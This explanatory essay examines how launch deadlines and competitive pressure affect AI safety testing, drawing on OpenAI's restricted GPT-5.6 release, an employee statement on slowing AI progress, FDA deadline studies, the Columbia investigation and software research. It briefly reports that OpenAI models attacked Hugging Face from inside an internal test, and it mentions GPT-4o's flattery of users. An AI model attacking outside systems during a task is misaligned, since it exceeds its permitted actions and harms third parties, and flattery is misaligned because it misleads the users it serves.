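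OpenAI had shown the government GPT-5.6 over the previous month and thought it might have to stagger the release. But it did not expect officials to approve each customer individually or to limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview began on 26 June, and the public got access 13 days later, on 9 July.

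OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive order that month had directed agencies to set up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release. But the Commerce Department had just used export controls to force Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, and lifted the controls only after Anthropic added cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing could delay its release by more than two weeks. One person who heard Altman's explanation said he had called the limited preview the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible.

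It is hard to tell how much the delay improved safety, because Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not describe them. He approved of government testing as long as it was "understandable, fair and quick". OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process "the long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from users and developers. That objection is fair when the process has no published criteria, but it would be weaker against a fixed test that every company had to pass. Such a test would also stop one company from gaining a lead because officials had delayed another.

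The episode shows that an outside authority can delay a launch even when the company wants to go ahead. The episode had much less effect on training and internal testing. Two days after GPT-5.6's public release, OpenAI models, including a version of GPT-5.6, began attacking Hugging Face from inside an internal test. A review of customers' access would not have covered that test.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

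Also in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement warns that AI that automates AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow such progress deliberately, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

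The signatories write that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They are in a position to know, and some of them make the decisions. They include Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

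Kaplan's signature is consistent with his defence of Anthropic's weaker promise in February. Someone who thinks only a joint slowdown would help can sensibly refuse to slow down alone and still ask for companies to slow down together. Critics may still find this convenient, since signing a statement requires nothing of an executive until somebody builds the tools. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in his comment that he would also like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government gets involved.

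The statement is good evidence that competitive pressure is widespread, but it doesn't identify any order to shorten a test or start a training run. The number of signatures is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were invited to sign, but it is much larger than the number of anonymous sources in any of the press reports. Fudenberg and Koh report that it later passed 1,300.

Governments have not yet given the employees what they asked for. On 29 September, five leading AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan writes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. He calculates that it would not slow the race, because each company still gains just as much by going faster.

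### The case for releasing early

Rare faults best illustrate the argument for iterative deployment, OpenAI's method of learning from a series of modest releases. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. A test with 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of catching the fault. If the public has a million conversations with the model every day, the fault will appear about ten times a day, and the company can fix it if somebody notices.

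Releasing smaller improvements more often may also make each surprise smaller. A company that waits two years and then releases everything at once gives schools, hospitals and security teams no time to adjust. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that prompt deployment also lets rivals and regulators see what a company can do, which makes mutual restraint easier to maintain.

The benefit of slowing down depends on where safety knowledge comes from. In Gan's calculation, delay helps because researchers keep learning while they wait. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to existing dangers, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. So if public use teaches things that researchers can't learn in a laboratory, a company that withholds a model loses some of the benefit of waiting. This probably applies to flattery and emotional reliance, which develop over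 many conversations with real people. It is less likely to apply to help with biological weapons, because a controlled trial can measure that danger without waiting for an attack that companies want to prevent.

A company can also learn many of the lessons of a full launch from a limited preview. About 20 partners used GPT-5.6 before its public release, while OpenAI continued testing. A preview will miss the rarest faults, but it gives the company time to fix the ones it finds before hundreds of millions of people have the model.

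The argument for early release therefore supports launching in small steps, but it gives little support to cutting the checks before each launch. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described a growing set of automated tests that could "keep up with this faster cadence", alongside deeper work by experts. If releases become more frequent and the experts' work takes as long as before, the company has to hire more experts, examine fewer models in depth or delay some launches.

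## What deadlines do to safety decisions in other fields

The AI cases can't show how often a deadline does harm, because there are too few and the companies hold most of the records. Other fields have better evidence. Researchers have measured the effects of deadlines on drug approval and software, and the official investigators of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia examined schedule pressure.

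### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return set deadlines for its reviews. The FDA had six months for "priority" drugs, which improve significantly on existing treatments, and 12 months for the rest, later cut to 10. It had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

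In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that drugs approved shortly before the FDA's review deadlines later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the finding. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with data covering a longer period.

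They first checked whether the deadlines had changed when decisions were made, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline was introduced, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadline was introduced, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

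The safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest, adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the maker's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts.

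An odds ratio of 6.92 is consistent with most of these drugs being safe. If 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn (an invented figure), that ratio would imply that about 12% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added controls they considered plausible, the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's objection to the 2008 article. They had a reason to defend the agency, but FDA staff are also well placed to spot wrong approval dates.

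Small errors can change the result a lot because withdrawals are rare. Suppose the FDA approved 100 drugs just before a deadline and makers later withdrew 12 of them, compared with 5 of the 237 other drugs. The odds ratio would be about 6.3. If four of the 12 had the wrong approval date and belonged in the other group, the odds ratio would fall to about 2.3.

Another difficulty is that reviewers probably approve straightforward drugs early and use all the available time on doubtful ones, so drugs approved near the deadline would have more problems even if nobody had rushed. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing these late approvals with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before the deadlines existed, and they say the result held. The check is sensible, but medicine and safety monitoring also changed between the two periods.

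The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made those decisions worse. If deadlines did make them worse, the damage may have come late in the review. Carpenter and colleagues suggested, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that hurried staff gave too little attention to labels and plans for managing known risks, which could leave doctors with poor warnings even for drugs that had passed every test.

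### Deadlines that nobody enforces

AI companies choose their own launch dates, so a study of informal deadlines may be more relevant to them than studies of formal ones. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays, although no explicit quota or financial year-end explains the pattern. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year.

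The drugs approved in these surges were linked to more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Cohen and colleagues think officials were trying to finish pending work and reviewed the drugs less strictly.

This pattern is harder to explain by how difficult the drugs were to review, since there is no obvious medical reason for a risky drug to be ready in December. Officials may still have put off awkward decisions until the end of the year. But the study makes it more plausible that a date can affect safety even when no law or fine enforces it.

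### The Columbia investigation

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) devotes part of a chapter to whether schedule pressure at NASA, the US space agency, contributed to the accident.

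Before Columbia's last mission, NASA was under pressure to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. It had promised that date and feared losing political support if the launch was late. The date was realistic when managers approved it in 2001, but technical problems then delayed other flights while the date stayed fixed. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Columbia's last mission did not go to the station, but managers planned to modify the shuttle right afterwards so that it could help meet the date.

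The Board had far better access than any outsider has had to an AI company. Its investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 formal interviews, according to its *Executive Summary*. Their evidence about the schedule included emails, the slides that managers showed NASA's head each month, and a screensaver from headquarters that counted down to the launch. Typically, more than half of the slides in the monthly briefings dealt with how many spare days were left.

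*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Harold Gehman, the Board's chairman, as saying that "every manager – to a person" denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker reported it. The Board decided that the weight of evidence supported the workers. The managers may have been sincere, since a manager who asks for a few spare days might not think of that as pressure. Workers said that NASA's can-do culture made it hard to admit that a date was impossible.

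The documents also showed that managers had reduced some tests, postponed or skipped others that NASA had previously called requirements, and planned to have staff work through holidays. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last mission. Managers were accepting extra risk to meet the launch date for Node 2, even though they estimated in December 2002 that they would miss it by one to two months.

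The Board was more careful about whether the pressure had helped to cause the accident. The key decision came after an October 2002 flight in which foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket. Staff who had studied the launch pictures recommended treating this as an "in-flight anomaly", which NASA would have had to resolve, or show to be harmless, before the next launch. Managers instead ordered an analysis due after the next launch, and later postponed it until after Columbia's flight. A long delay to the next launch would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit and made the Node 2 date impossible to meet.

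The timing fits schedule pressure, but there was another explanation. Foam had been coming off the fuel tanks since the first shuttle flight in 1981 and had never caused the loss of a shuttle, so managers had gradually stopped seeing it as a danger. The Board called this the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. It concluded only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about the foam.

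The Board was therefore confident on two of the three questions for assessing a claim of pressure. It found that leaders had pressed staff and that the work had changed, but it was not confident that the change had caused the harm. Elsewhere it used stronger language, such as "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement", but that phrase describes the pressure, not its effect on the foam decision. The Board could not settle whether the change caused the harm after seven months with NASA's records, so press reports are unlikely to settle the same question about an AI company.

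The Board accepted the use of deadlines but recommended that NASA match its schedule to the available resources and regularly check that any extra risk was understood and acceptable.

### Faster work and more faults in software

Studies of software developers give a more favourable picture of time pressure. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers, some of which measured results in companies or experiments. Seven papers found that pressure improved efficiency, two that it helped only up to a point, and two that it reduced it. The review concludes that small to medium pressure is good for efficiency.

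Nine papers found that quality was worse under pressure and three found that it was better, but in two of those three the difference could easily have been due to chance. The third reported a simple correlation without adjusting for other differences between projects. This count is a poor guide to the size of the effect, and it gives a small student experiment as much weight as a study of hundreds of projects.

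One study of projects spread over several sites measured time pressure by how many tasks ran at once. The expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest pressure than at the least. At a telecoms company, staff blamed time pressure for 40% of defects. They blamed it for 70% of faulty or inefficient algorithms but 17% of missing or wrong functions. Another study found no clear increase in defects on projects with shortened schedules.

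The most useful result for AI testing comes from an experiment on manual software testing, in which testers under time pressure each found fewer faults but found more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find about as many faults with 59% less effort, or 71% more faults with the same effort, though someone would have to remove the duplicates.

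This gives some support to OpenAI's claim that a week was enough to test GPT-4o in 2024, since the company had booked evaluators in several cities. But more testers help mainly with faults that one person can find quickly. They would be much less likely to catch a problem that appears only after weeks of conversation. They also give reviewers more results to read in the same short time.

Spare time in a schedule can also help a team meet its deadlines. One large software company added periods when developers stopped coding and had no assigned tasks. Teams that did this kept to their schedules better, apparently because they had time to deal with surprises. NASA had used up the spare time in its schedule by December 2002.

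### What carries over to AI

In all these fields, a late product is easier to notice than a weak safety check. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Customers and investors will notice if an AI model is a month late, but they are unlikely to learn that red-teaming took four days when the team had asked for ten, because system cards rarely give enough dates to work this out.

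Faults in AI models can also emerge long after launch. About 15 months after releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI published figures showing the model's weakness in long conversations about self-harm. In the meantime, a company may take the lack of visible harm as evidence that its shortened tests were adequate. NASA's managers made this mistake when they approved the shuttle flight before Columbia's last, partly because foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. Likewise, an AI company that skips an uplift trial for three models without incident has learned very little about the fourth.

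AI differs from these fields in that a company can change or withdraw most models within hours. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's flattery overnight in April 2025 by changing the model's written instructions, whereas Columbia's damaged wing needed a physical repair. AI companies can therefore reasonably accept more risk of faults that users will notice quickly and that do little lasting damage. This argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which people keep after downloading, or to cases where a model has already helped someone build a weapon. It also doesn't apply to accidents before release, such as the Hugging Face breach.

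AI also has no outside approval deadline like the FDA's. A drug's deadline is set by the date its maker applies, so researchers can tell which approvals came just before it. An AI company can set a release date privately, move it, and announce only the final one. Its leaders can legally postpone a launch, which should make delay easier. But they stand to gain from the release, and they are judging their own product, while the FDA's reviewers judge other companies' products.

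For these reasons, the odds ratios from the drug studies should not be applied to AI launches. A similar study of AI would need the first planned date for each launch, the start and end dates of each test, and a common way of counting faults found later. It would also have far fewer cases than the 337 drugs, which were not enough to settle the argument about the FDA.
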